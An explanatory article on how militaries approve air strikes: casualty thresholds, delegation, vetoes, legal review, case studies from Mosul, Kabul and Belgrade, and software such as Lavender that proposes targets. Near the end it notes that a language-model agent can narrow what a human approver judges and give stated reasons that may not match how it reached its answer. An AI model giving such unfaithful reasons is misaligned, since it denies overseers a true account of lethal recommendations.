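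The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, regretted the change because having a number had forced commanders to discuss how much civilian harm they would accept. Her point is good, but staff may come to treat a published or well-known number as an allowance.

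### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders never to treat a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. The method assumes that weapons work properly. It leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody could predict and secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off ammunition or fuel at the target. Analysts may also be using old imagery, though they must alert the commander if it is more than 90 days old.

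Dynamic targeting may leave no time for a full analysis. In that case, a controller on the ground or a pilot can make a *field estimate*, usually by voice over the radio. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that increases the risk, and they want at least one certified analyst in the chain of approval.

The Joint Chiefs report that feedback from operations indicates most collateral damage incidents result from attacking the wrong target. This error comes before any of these calculations, so an analyst can measure every distance correctly and still produce a worthless estimate if the supposed militants in the car are a family. U.S. Central Command found that its forces mistook a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, for an al-Qaeda target and killed him in Syria in 2023.

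Wrong beliefs about who is nearby do similar damage. At Baghuz in Syria in 2019, according to Arab News, an American ground commander authorised a strike after receiving confirmation that no civilians were in the area, and later learned that there were. In Kabul in August 2021, US forces killed ten civilians in an attack on a car they believed was carrying a bomb. The investigators' *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) records that the assessment of who was in the target area was inaccurate, and attributes the deaths partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

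In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes, staff estimate that 80 will harm no civilians, 15 will harm between one and five, and five will harm more than five. Only strikes above the cut-off of five civilians go to a senior commander, who therefore reviews five strikes. If a tenth of the "zero" estimates are wrong, eight strikes that harm civilians will get no senior review, which is more than the five the commander reviews.

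Lowering the cut-off to zero would send the commander 20 strikes instead of five but would still miss all eight, because the threshold depends on the staff's estimates and the estimate for each of the eight was zero. Sending up all 100 would include the eight, but the commander would see those same estimates. To stop the eight, the commander would have to know something the staff did not or ask a question the staff had not asked.

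It may therefore be more useful to investigate a sample of the strikes with estimates of zero afterwards, to find out how often those estimates were wrong. One proposal quoted by Defense Daily was to recalibrate the method against actual results. This could help commanders as well as civilians, because any estimates that are too high rule out strikes that would have been safe. The Pentagon says that the process is already rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes.

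### The campaign against Islamic State

The United States began bombing Islamic State in Iraq in August 2014 and in Syria the following month. At first, nearly all strikes that put civilians at risk needed approval from the four-star head of US Central Command in Tampa, Florida. From autumn 2015, Central Command moved much of this authority to the general running the campaign, Sean MacFarland. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that MacFarland or his deputy could now accept the risk to civilians, a change that Warren called "incremental". Lower-ranking officers could decide in some cases, while the riskiest strikes still needed approval from Central Command or the White House.

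Warren said that this would lead only to faster strikes, not to more civilian casualties. But the Pentagon was also raising the number of civilian casualties it would accept. Six defence officials told Military Times that the rules had previously allowed for civilian casualties only in very limited cases, and that several areas now had a limit of up to ten. Making both changes at once lets a less senior officer accept a greater risk to civilians, and makes it very hard to separate the effects of the two changes afterwards.

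The second round of delegation came during the battle for Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. By December 2016 the Iraqi army had been fighting there for two months. It had suffered heavy losses, and some front lines had not moved for weeks. On 26 December MacFarland's successor, Stephen Townsend, issued a directive that sent more American advisers to the front with Iraqi units. It also let some of them call in air strikes without going through a *strike cell*, a control centre where staff assess requests, according to CFJC Today's *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017). One adviser, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, said requests like his would previously have gone "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

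Central Command had amended the rules so that Townsend could delegate his authority over certain strikes to subordinates. According to The Cipher Brief, his spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, told reporters that every strike still needed approval from both a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer, and that the standard of care had not changed. Generals also continued to approve some planned attacks. U.S. Central Command's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2022) describes staff presenting an Islamic State headquarters to the land commander's targeting board on 14 January 2017.

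### The Mosul strike of 17 March 2017

The strike that drew the most attention to these changes took place in the al-Jadidah district of west Mosul. Iraqi troops were advancing that morning when two snipers fired on them from the second storey of a house. Iraqi commanders asked for an air strike, and the request went to the coalition's strike cell in Erbil, about 80 kilometres away.

Brigadier General Matthew Isler led the US investigation and described what happened next in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017). Staff in Erbil checked intelligence on enemy activity, the position of friendly troops and past reports of where civilians lived. The target engagement authority, whose name and rank Isler does not give, confirmed that the snipers were a valid target. This officer chose a guided bomb with 192 pounds of explosive and a delayed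 fuse, expecting it to damage only the second floor. Engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20% of the building.

Instead, the house collapsed. The bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed inside, which were at least four times as powerful as the bomb. The collapse killed 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors, and the explosion killed four more next door. Witnesses said another 36 people might have been in the building, but Isler could not establish what had happened to them. Airwars, which records civilian harm from air strikes, therefore lists the coalition as conceding between 105 and 141 deaths.

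Isler concluded that the strike was lawful and that the approving officer did not know about the civilians and "could not have predicted" their presence. The Iraqi soldiers had watched the building for three days and seen nobody go in. But they could not see its north side, and bad weather hampered the coalition's drones on 15 and 16 March, according to Air Force Times' *U.S. military* (2017). The officer in Erbil approved the strike on the basis that the observers had seen no civilians, although nobody had established that the building was empty.

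The conclusion about the explosives is also open to argument. Nobody could have known that this house held a large store of them, but by Isler's own account, coalition surveillance and Iraqi troops had watched fighters drive families from their homes and plant bombs in the district. That was a reason to suspect that displaced people were sheltering nearby and that a small bomb might cause a large explosion. The standard estimate covered neither possibility, because it excludes secondary explosions and can include only civilians whom staff know about or have reason to expect.

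Amnesty International criticised the coalition for using weapons too powerful for crowded streets and taking inadequate precautions. Its adviser Donatella Rovera also accepted that there was "no easy option" while Islamic State was stopping people from leaving. Connecticut Public (2017) reported that, within weeks of the strike, Iraqi and American officials said they would slow the offensive and carry out fewer air strikes.

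### Did delegation cause more harm?

Townsend told reporters on 28 March 2017 that the new rules had played no part in the rise in civilian deaths, according to The Washington Times (2017). He called the changes "relatively minor adjustments" and blamed the fighting, which had moved into the older and denser western half of the city, where Islamic State had spent more than two years preparing its defences. His explanation is plausible, but he was not a neutral judge of the directive because he had issued it.

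The Mosul strike is weak evidence against delegation, although people often cite it that way. It went through a strike cell, so it did not use the shortcut Townsend had given advisers at the front. It would probably not have gone to Tampa even under the rules of early 2015, because the expected harm was low. The targets were two snipers firing at friendly troops, and there were no known civilians in the building. If the decision had gone to Tampa, the general there would have received the same report from the same observers.

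Deaths on this scale also occurred before most authority was delegated. In June 2015, when Central Command still held most of it, coalition aircraft attacked a car-bomb factory at Hawija in northern Iraq, in a planned strike with time for review. The US inquiry's *Executive Summary* (2015) describes a large secondary explosion that destroyed 136 buildings, and finds that the attack probably caused civilian casualties. Control at a more senior level had not corrected for the same gap in the method.

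Delegation may still have contributed to the harm. Its main effect may have been to increase the number and pace of strikes, which investigators could not see by examining a single strike. The bomb that hit the house was the sixth of 81 weapons the coalition used to support the Iraqi advance that day. If requests had taken longer to approve, there would have been fewer strikes, and some would have happened after the weather cleared or the civilians left. But more Iraqi soldiers might have died waiting for help.

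To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the number of civilians killed per strike before and after each change, for similar targets in similar places. The military's own casualty counts are a poor basis for this. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites New York Times investigations that found basic flaws in how the Pentagon had dismissed claims of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Delegation and greater civilian harm coincided in Mosul, but the evidence does not show that one caused the other. It also does not show that delegation caused the claimed benefits. Iraqi forces advanced faster and lost fewer soldiers after the December directive, but they also had American advisers beside them on that scale for the first time.

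### The 2025 loosening of US strike rules

Although Hegseth reserved the first boat strike for himself some months later, in February 2025 he signed a directive that eased White House control over air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields, as CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports. Under President Biden, planned strikes of this kind went through the Joint Staff and the White House and typically targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. Hegseth signed the directive at a meeting with the leaders of US Africa Command, and officials were not sure whether other regional commands had received it.

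Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* describes a new test under which senior officers may attack without asking the White House if the target already has an official terrorist designation. Military leaders had complained that they lost targets because the old process was so slow.

This threshold depends on who the target is, whereas the cut-off used against Islamic State depended on how many civilians a strike might harm. Designation applies to an organisation and is usually decided in Washington long before any particular attack, so it does not show whether a man in a Somali village belongs to the group or who else is in the building with him. Officials did not say whether earlier safeguards, such as confirming the target from two independent kinds of intelligence, still applied. One senior defence official told CBS News that the faster process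 could weaken terrorist groups sooner but would also raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

US forces carried out more than 100 air strikes in Somalia in 2025, compared with about ten in 2024. A tenfold increase would produce more mistakes even if each strike were as careful as before. But the administration also wanted a more aggressive campaign, and a president who wants more strikes can approve them personally. The totals are therefore not enough to determine how much of the increase came from moving the decision to commanders, or whether individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians.

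### The case for delegation and its critics

Speed is the usual argument for delegation, and it is strongest when friendly troops are under fire. When Iraqi soldiers near Mosul came under mortar attack, Browning could ask for help with a phone call. He usually worked beside the Iraqi brigadier whose men were being shelled, so he understood the local situation better than a general in another country could. Delegating decisions on routine targets also leaves senior officers more time for the difficult ones.

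Critics reply that senior officers have broader knowledge and more options than junior ones. According to the Pentagon's own law of war manual, quoted in The Cipher Brief, they are likely to have a better understanding of a target's importance to the whole campaign, and they can take more precautions because they control more resources. A colonel with one drone may have to act on what it shows, while a general can send two more or decide that the target is not worth the risk. The Cipher Brief nevertheless defends the 2016 change as a rational decision to give up some of this wider view for agility. The junior commander remains bound by the same law, and the senior one can take the authority back.

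That answer works only if senior commanders find out how their subordinates are using the authority. Reviewing only the strikes known to have gone wrong is not enough, because a force that fails to notice civilians before an attack may not find their bodies afterwards. In Mosul, rubble hid the bodies until people dug them out, and the Iraqi observers initially reported only that the bomb had destroyed the snipers' position.

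Another reason to delegate is that an enemy may cut off communications. Major Candace Valentine, a military lawyer writing in the Marine Corps Gazette (2025), imagines a captain commanding a missile unit on a small Japanese island. The unit has been out of contact with headquarters for two days, a fishing boat offshore is jamming its radios, and armed aircraft are overhead. The captain must decide whether to fire without consulting a superior or a lawyer, and could start a war by firing or lose the unit by waiting.

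Valentine proposes "springing" authority, which headquarters approves in advance but which takes effect only under stated conditions, such as a sustained loss of contact and warnings of an attack. She answers the objection that captains lack experience by pointing to training and the conditions themselves. She responds to the fear that isolated units will act at cross-purposes by arguing that they may do so anyway if nobody has planned for their isolation. She also argues that the risk of escalation is no greater than under existing self-defence rules.

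Her last argument holds if the new authority covers only what self-defence already allows, but then the captain gains little from it. If it allows more, such as attacking a ship that has not yet threatened the unit, an enemy who can jam the radios would have some control over when the captain may fire, and might jam them to provoke an attack. Headquarters can reduce this danger by requiring a sign of hostile action besides the loss of contact, limiting the authority to named kinds of target, and ending it as soon as contact returns.

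## Requiring several people to agree

A government that does not trust one person to decide, whether a minister or a captain, can require several people to agree before an attack, in the hope that one of them will notice what the others have missed.

### Ways to share the decision

In a sequence of approvals, each official must sign off on a proposed target before it goes to the next. On a targeting board, operations staff, intelligence analysts, planners and lawyers examine the target together, and usually a commander then decides. Someone with a veto can stop an attack but cannot order one. If legal review is binding, a lawyer's finding that a target is unlawful stops the attack, but if the review is advisory, the commander may attack anyway.

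The arrangements differ in what happens when one person has doubts. An analyst with doubts may persuade a whole board, or the board may overlook those doubts in its discussion. When officials sign in sequence, the last to sign may never hear of them. Only a veto guarantees that one person with doubts can stop the attack.

### American counterterrorism rules from 2011 to 2024

The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* uses a leaked Pentagon study to describe how the US military approved attacks on suspected terrorists in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. A special operations task force built a case against a suspect, which then went to the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense, two committees of senior national security officials and finally President Obama. CBS News reports that a strike needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president. It does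 not list them all, but there are also seven stages in the process described here.

Obama approved each target but not the individual strikes. His approval gave the task force 60 days to attack. Before striking, the task force also needed agreement from the regional command, the American ambassador, the CIA's station chief and, in principle, the government of the country concerned. A slide in the study summed up the rule as "One Disagrees = STOP".

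The foreign government's veto was weaker in practice. Somalia's security minister told The Intercept that the Americans sometimes gave notice only during the operation. A former Yemeni official said the Americans had almost never coordinated strikes with President Ali Abdullah Saleh.

Lawfare took the leaked slides as evidence of a "deliberate, individualized process", and pointed out that the slides came from people who found the process a nuisance and had no reason to advertise it. The numbers partly support this, since the military had only 16 authorised targets in Yemen in June 2012. But careful selection of those targets did not prevent attacks from killing many other people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 54 US attacks there in 2011 and 2012, which killed at least 293 people, 55 of them civilians. The CIA, which had its own target list, probably carried out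 some of these attacks.

A former special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the whole case if the 60-day limit passed, which could pressure the task force to shoot while it still had permission.

In May 2013 Obama approved written rules for attacks outside active war zones. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. Capture had to be unfeasible, and a named target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. A proposal could go to the deputies, the second-ranking officials of the departments involved, only if the chief lawyer of the agency proposing the target had confirmed that an attack would be lawful.

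Under these rules, a dissent no longer stopped the process. If the heads of the relevant departments all agreed, the head of the proposing agency could approve the target after informing the president. If they disagreed and the agency head still wanted to go ahead, the president decided. The president also decided whenever the target was an American.

President Trump replaced this system in his first term. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), agencies proposed "operating principles" that could cover a whole campaign and set out who could approve the attacks in it. Officials from several departments still had to review the plan, but they no longer had to review every named target. The rules still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that sued to obtain the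 rules, says the rules loosened the standard for establishing that the target was present and passed presidential authority to regional commanders.

In October 2022 President Biden took back the power to approve individual targets by name. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* again required near certainty that the target was present, and it required officials to review the list of approved targets every year. Striking anyone not on the list needed a special exception from the president. The requirement for presidential permission applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria (Kokotakis, 2023, *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*). Hegseth eased these controls in February 2025.

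The 2022 rules did not restrict strikes to defend American troops or allied forces under attack. The exception for allies is large. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, cites reports that strikes to defend allies are especially dangerous to civilians because often no Americans are present to check the allied force's account. Huntley is a former Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces on air strikes.

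### NATO's targets in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its repression of Kosovo's Albanian majority. *Lapses in Strategy and Implementation*, a chapter in a RAND history of the war, shows that all 19 member governments had to agree before the campaign moved to a new phase, and that they voted on new categories of target. Only Britain, France and the United States reviewed individual targets, mainly those that were politically sensitive or close to civilians. One US Air Force general was therefore exaggerating in the complaint that "19 separate architects" were revising the plans every day.

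Even within the military, approving a target took many steps. Planners in Belgium and Germany assembled a file on each one, lawyers checked it, and a board passed it to an admiral in Naples. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, then reviewed every target himself and sometimes had to telephone NATO's secretary general at the last minute to plead for one.

Seeking approval from more senior people delayed strikes in the Kosovo war and made at least one less effective. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, cites a study of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved. Of these, 495 needed approval from someone more senior, which often took another two weeks. More than 150 targets still lacked approval when the war ended. Planners proposed several targets in order to shut down an oil refinery, but received permission for only some of them, so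 the strike did not fully disable it.

Some senior officers told the GAO that the campaign lasted two or three times as long as it needed to. They assumed that heavier bombing at the start would have made Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, give in sooner, but nobody can test that. The reviews were meant to keep allied governments' support as well as to ensure accuracy. Several of these governments faced voters or coalition partners who opposed the war, and a badly chosen target might have led them to withdraw their support. The GAO accepts that these restrictions may have kept the alliance united.

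### National vetoes in coalitions

In more recent coalitions, each country has usually appointed a *red card holder*, an officer who can refuse to let its forces carry out an attack. Utrecht University describes the job as keeping a country's forces within the limits set by its government, with help from a team of lawyers and intelligence specialists. The veto covers only that country's forces, so the coalition may be able to send another country's aircraft.

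A red card is of little use to an officer who knows only what the coalition tells them. Dutch aircraft bombed the car-bomb factory at Hawija in 2015, and a Dutch red card holder could have refused the strike. An independent committee led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager examined why the strike harmed civilians (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). According to Just Security, the committee found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not check what the Americans gave them. There was also no Dutch military lawyer present to advise the red card holder.

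Just Security reports that the ministry has since promised to include legal and intelligence expertise in the approval of every strike. Specialists could spot gaps in an American file and ask about them, but they would often need information from another source to discover that the file was wrong.

### What a military lawyer can stop

According to Huntley, the lawyer in an American strike cell has no formal power to approve or veto targets. A former American commander told The Economist, in an interview quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, that a lawyer tells the commander, "You can do that, but here are the consequences."

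A good lawyer can still prevent a strike by asking questions. Huntley used to ask how recent the intelligence was and what connected a person to the enemy. He wanted analysts to give "specific and articulable facts" instead of a general impression. If a car was driving towards American troops, he would want to know whether it had left a known bomb factory or whether anyone had intercepted a call about an attack. He could also ask whether a different weapon would work with less risk to civilians.

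Lawyers come closest to a veto when they point out that the expected civilian harm exceeds the limit a commander may approve. That commander then cannot lawfully approve the attack, though the lawyers have not forbidden it.

All of this depends on involving the lawyer early. Huntley thinks a lawyer who waits in an office for questions has failed, because nobody can judge proportionality without knowing the mission, the weapon and the intelligence behind the estimate. Even a well-informed lawyer relies on facts that others gathered, and Huntley says lawyers should not substitute their own opinions for the specialists'.

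The argument for keeping legal advice non-binding is that the commander is responsible for the attack and understands its military value. If the lawyer's approval were required, a commander might also treat it as settling every doubt. But an advisory system works only if commanders want candid advice and lawyers feel safe giving it.

Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025. He told reporters that he did not want "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief", according to CBS News, and also said he was looking for the best possible lawyers. Military lawyers had no veto, so they could not have blocked a lawful order. The dismissals are more likely to affect junior lawyers, who may now think an unwelcome opinion could end their careers.

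The Pentagon has also cut the staff who study where civilians are and investigate reports of harm to them. Hvylya, again citing The Economist, reports that the cut was 90% and that Central Command's team is at a third of its former strength. These specialists did not approve strikes either, but they could supply facts about civilians that the people choosing the targets did not have.

### The Israeli Supreme Court's conditions

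Courts can add a check after an attack. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israel killed people it accused of organising attacks. Two human rights groups asked the Israeli Supreme Court to stop these targeted killings. In December 2006 the court ruled, in a judgment by Aharon Barak, that the legality of each killing would depend on its facts, and it declined to ban the practice or approve it in general.

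Barak treated members of militant groups as civilians, who lose their legal protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. He read this broadly enough to include people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out. The army had to meet four conditions:

1. It needs well-founded information about who the person is and what they have done, and it bears a heavy burden of proof.
2. It may not kill the person if a less harmful method, such as arrest, is feasible.
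3. The expected harm to other civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage.
4. Afterwards, there must be a thorough and independent investigation into whether the army identified the right person and what happened to anyone else. In suitable cases, the state should compensate innocent people.

The court did not say how many officers must approve an attack. But it did require an investigation, and investigators could learn who was actually in the building, which adding another approver would not reveal.

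An Israeli commission's 2011 report on an earlier attack shows the value and limits of this. In 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas military leader, and killed more than a dozen civilians, most of them women and children. Senior officials had discussed the operation beforehand and postponed it over concern for civilians. Nearly nine years after the attack, the commission found that the harm was disproportionate but unintended, blamed faulty intelligence about who was nearby, and did not recommend prosecuting anyone.

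### How much each extra reviewer adds

A calculation with invented figures shows why long approval chains can work less well than expected. Suppose 10% of wrong targets result from an error in a source that all reviewers use, such as an outdated map, and none of them can detect the error. Each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other wrong targets but wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones. Any reviewer can stop the attack.

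With *n* reviewers, the shares are:

*wrong targets approved = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20ⁿ*

*valid targets rejected = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*

| Reviewers | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 5% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 10.0% | 30.2% |

A second reviewer is well worth having because it halves the share of wrong targets approved. Going from three reviewers to seven barely reduces that share and more than doubles the share of valid targets that the force loses. No number of reviewers can bring the share of wrong targets approved below 10%.

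Better information helps more than adding reviewers. If a separate source exposed half of the shared errors, three reviewers would approve about 5.8% of wrong targets, well below the rate for seven reviewers without it. The Pentagon study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia described a rule that required two forms of intelligence to confirm the target's presence, with nothing to contradict them. This helps only if the two are independent. An intercepted call and a drone video are not independent if the call is the only reason the analysts think the man in the video is a terrorist.

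The single veto also blocks many valid targets. If stopping an attack took two objections out of seven, the reviewers would reject only 4.4% of valid targets and still approve just over 10% of wrong ones. But a lone objector may know something that nobody else does. A sensible compromise is to let one objection pause the attack until somebody has checked the objection. The 2013 American rules had a version of this, in which disagreement sent the decision to the president.

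Real reviewers probably do worse than these figures suggest because they are not independent. The fifth official to see a file knows that four others have signed it and may read it less carefully. However, wrongly approving an attack is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one. A force can often attack a wrongly rejected target another day, unless the target gets away and kills someone first, but it cannot undo an attack on a family.

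### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet explained to Congress how several layers of review had failed.

An intelligence officer had the agency's street address but not its coordinates. He estimated its position with a land navigation method that gives only an approximate location, and picked the wrong building. The CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody asked how he had located the building. Reviewers at the military's European Command and the Joint Staff then compared the coordinates with a database entry that came from the same work, so they matched. Every database that listed the embassy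 still placed it at an address about four miles away, which it had left in 1996. The collateral damage estimate therefore showed nothing sensitive nearby.

Some American officials had visited the new embassy, but nobody consulted them. Another intelligence officer, who had no part in the approvals, heard about the target by chance and remembered that the supply agency was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. He later found information that supported him, but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he came back and called again, the aircraft was already on its way.

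John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told the same hearing that he knew of no other strike in the campaign that had failed in this way, and called this one "unique" (Hamre, 1999). Such errors may therefore be rare among all targets. They could still make up a good part of the wrong targets that get through review, because reviewers catch the easier mistakes.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

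Three days before this strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence that Islamic State might use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. They began following one after it stopped near a building they had linked to the group.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. For about eight hours, drone crews and analysts watched him collect a bag, give colleagues lifts and load containers into the boot. The containers held water for his home, where the supply had failed, but the crews and analysts thought they held explosives. A drone fired a missile as he pulled into his family's courtyard, killing him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

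The military treated this as a self-defence strike, so it did not go through the long approval process used for planned counterterrorism strikes. Several people could still have objected. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found that they had sincerely believed the car was a threat. Because of confirmation bias, each stop the car made seemed to support that belief. In the terms of the calculation, the watchers' judgments were not independent, because all of them had started from the same report about a white Corolla.

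Reporters from the New York Times later discovered the shared error by speaking to Ahmadi's colleagues and obtaining security-camera footage of him filling the containers with water. A strike cell could hardly have done all that in eight hours, but the information came from people who knew him, and more drone video would not have supplied it.

Another reviewer might have caught one of the mistakes. Said's team found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though he stressed that viewers would have had to be looking for it. He recommended that the strike cell include a red team, share information better and check more carefully for civilians, especially children.

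Said found no violation of the law of war and left discipline to commanders. General Kenneth McKenzie of Central Command and General Richard Clarke of Special Operations Command recommended no punishments. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted their advice in December 2021. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, blamed the deaths on a breakdown in process, not on any individual's negligence or misconduct.

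## Letting software propose targets

The reviewers who failed to identify the Chinese embassy and the officers who misjudged Zemari Ahmadi's car were assessing targets that other people had proposed. Software now proposes many targets. With a decision-support system, a person still approves each attack, so the formal authority to attack has not changed. But that person sees only the targets the software proposes, and somebody else usually chose its settings.

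### From sensor to suggestion

In the case of the truck that pulled into a shed at the edge of a town, software could help at five points.

1. It fuses data, joining the drone's video, a radar track and an intercepted radio call into a single mark on a map.
2. It detects objects. An image-recognition program draws a box round the truck and labels it a rocket launcher, with a confidence figure of, say, 87%.
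3. It scores people. If the staff want to know who the driver is, a program can rate how closely his calls, contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters.
4. It ranks targets by the commander's priorities, so that the launcher appears above a parked supply lorry.
5. It suggests a weapon and a unit within range, and can draft the order.

A mistake at the first step carries through to the last. If the program wrongly links a farmer's truck to a fighter's radio call and identifies the truck as a launcher, the ranking and the choice of weapon may both be sensible for a launcher, even though there isn't one.

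*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that these systems pass information directly to other military computers, so nobody has to retype it. This saves time and prevents typing errors, but it also removes a step where somebody had to look at the coordinates.

### Image recognition and language models

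Image recognition software learns from large numbers of pictures that people have labelled. Its accuracy is fairly easy to measure, because testers can show it new pictures of tanks and count the mistakes. According to figures from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which journalists published in 2024, soldiers identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, while the military's Maven software managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Later versions may well be better, and a commander can at least ask for their measured accuracy.

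A language model, the technology behind chatbots, works mainly with text. It can summarise 40 intelligence reports about the shed, answer questions about them, or rank a list of targets and give reasons. Its mistakes are harder to count, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one report that mattered. A summary that gave the Yugoslav supply agency's coordinates without the rough method used to find them would have made that error even harder to catch.

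In some newer systems, called *agents*, a language model plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a commander who suspects that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks which one. Older software could handle this request only if someone had programmed it to do so in advance. An agent could choose which cameras to consult, notice a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and name the most likely truck.

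Davidovic objects that by the time the software proposes a target, it has already decided what to look for, which evidence to trust and when to stop looking, so the person approving the target has little left to judge. Davidovic argues that militaries therefore cannot justify using such agents to combine data or manage battles when lives are at stake, but considers a ban unrealistic.

One reply is that human staff have always made these choices for commanders. The officer who approved the Mosul strike had not watched the house either. But a commander can ask an analyst how she knows and hear her hesitate. A language model will also give reasons if asked, but they may not match how it reached the answer.

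### How a score becomes a list

An invented example shows how much a score can determine before anyone approves an attack. A territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A classifier, a program that sorts people into groups, flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

*correct names = 0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000*

*wrong names = 0.01 × 980,000 = 9,800*

*share of the list that is wrong = 9,800 ÷ 27,800 = 35%*

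The classifier labels 98.8% of the population correctly, but more than a third of the people on its list are not fighters. Non-fighters outnumber fighters by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them adds thousands of people to the list.

Most classifiers of this kind give each person a score, and an officer chooses the cut-off above which people go on the list. Moving the cut-off changes the rates of both kinds of error. The rates in the strict and loose rows below are also invented.

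| Cut-off | Fighters listed | Others listed | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14,000 (70%) | 1,960 (0.2%) | 12% |
| Original | 18,000 (90%) | 9,800 (1%) | 35% |
| Loose | 19,000 (95%) | 29,400 (3%) | 61% |

If the force runs short of targets and an officer moves from the original cut-off to the loose one, the list grows by 20,600 names, and 95% of those added are wrong.

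The list can also get worse even if nobody changes the settings. If 15,000 of the fighters die or flee, the same classifier will flag 4,500 of the remaining 5,000 and about 9,800 other people, so 69% of the list will be wrong. A test done at the start of a war may therefore overstate the list's accuracy a few months later.

Ranking narrows the choice further. A force that can attack 200 people a day will work down from the top of the list, and the order depends on how the formula scores targets. If it gives higher scores to people who are easy to locate, men who sleep at home with their phones on will rank above commanders in tunnels. The approver can reject any of the 200 files, but may not know that a stricter cut-off would have kept thousands of names off the list. The choice of cut-off can determine more deaths than the approval of any single strike, so it should need approval from someone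 at least as senior.

### Lavender

The fullest public account of such a list is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call into Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used in Gaza. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war that began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF deny much of it.

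The officers said that Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Programmers had given it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

In a February 2023 talk, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used *positive unlabelled learning* (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. In this method, developers train the program on data about some people they believe are militants and a much larger group whose status is unconfirmed. The method suits cases where nobody has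 a list of confirmed civilians, but without that list developers cannot directly measure how often the program flags a civilian.

The signs that raised a person's score could also fit civilians. In a book, the unit's commander suggests several signs for a system like this, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Bombing makes ordinary people change phones and move house too. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the training data had included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he didn't regard as militants.

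According to the officers, about two weeks into the war analysts checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed staff to adopt the lists without examining why the system had chosen anyone. If the error rate stayed at 10%, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people not affiliated with Hamas.

The 90% figure probably did not hold. It applied only to the cut-off in force when the analysts took the sample, and a senior officer, "B.", said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". With a sample of that size, chance alone would move the result by only about three percentage points. The figure also depended on what the analysts counted as affiliation, since a Hamas-employed policeman might pass that test without being a fighter.

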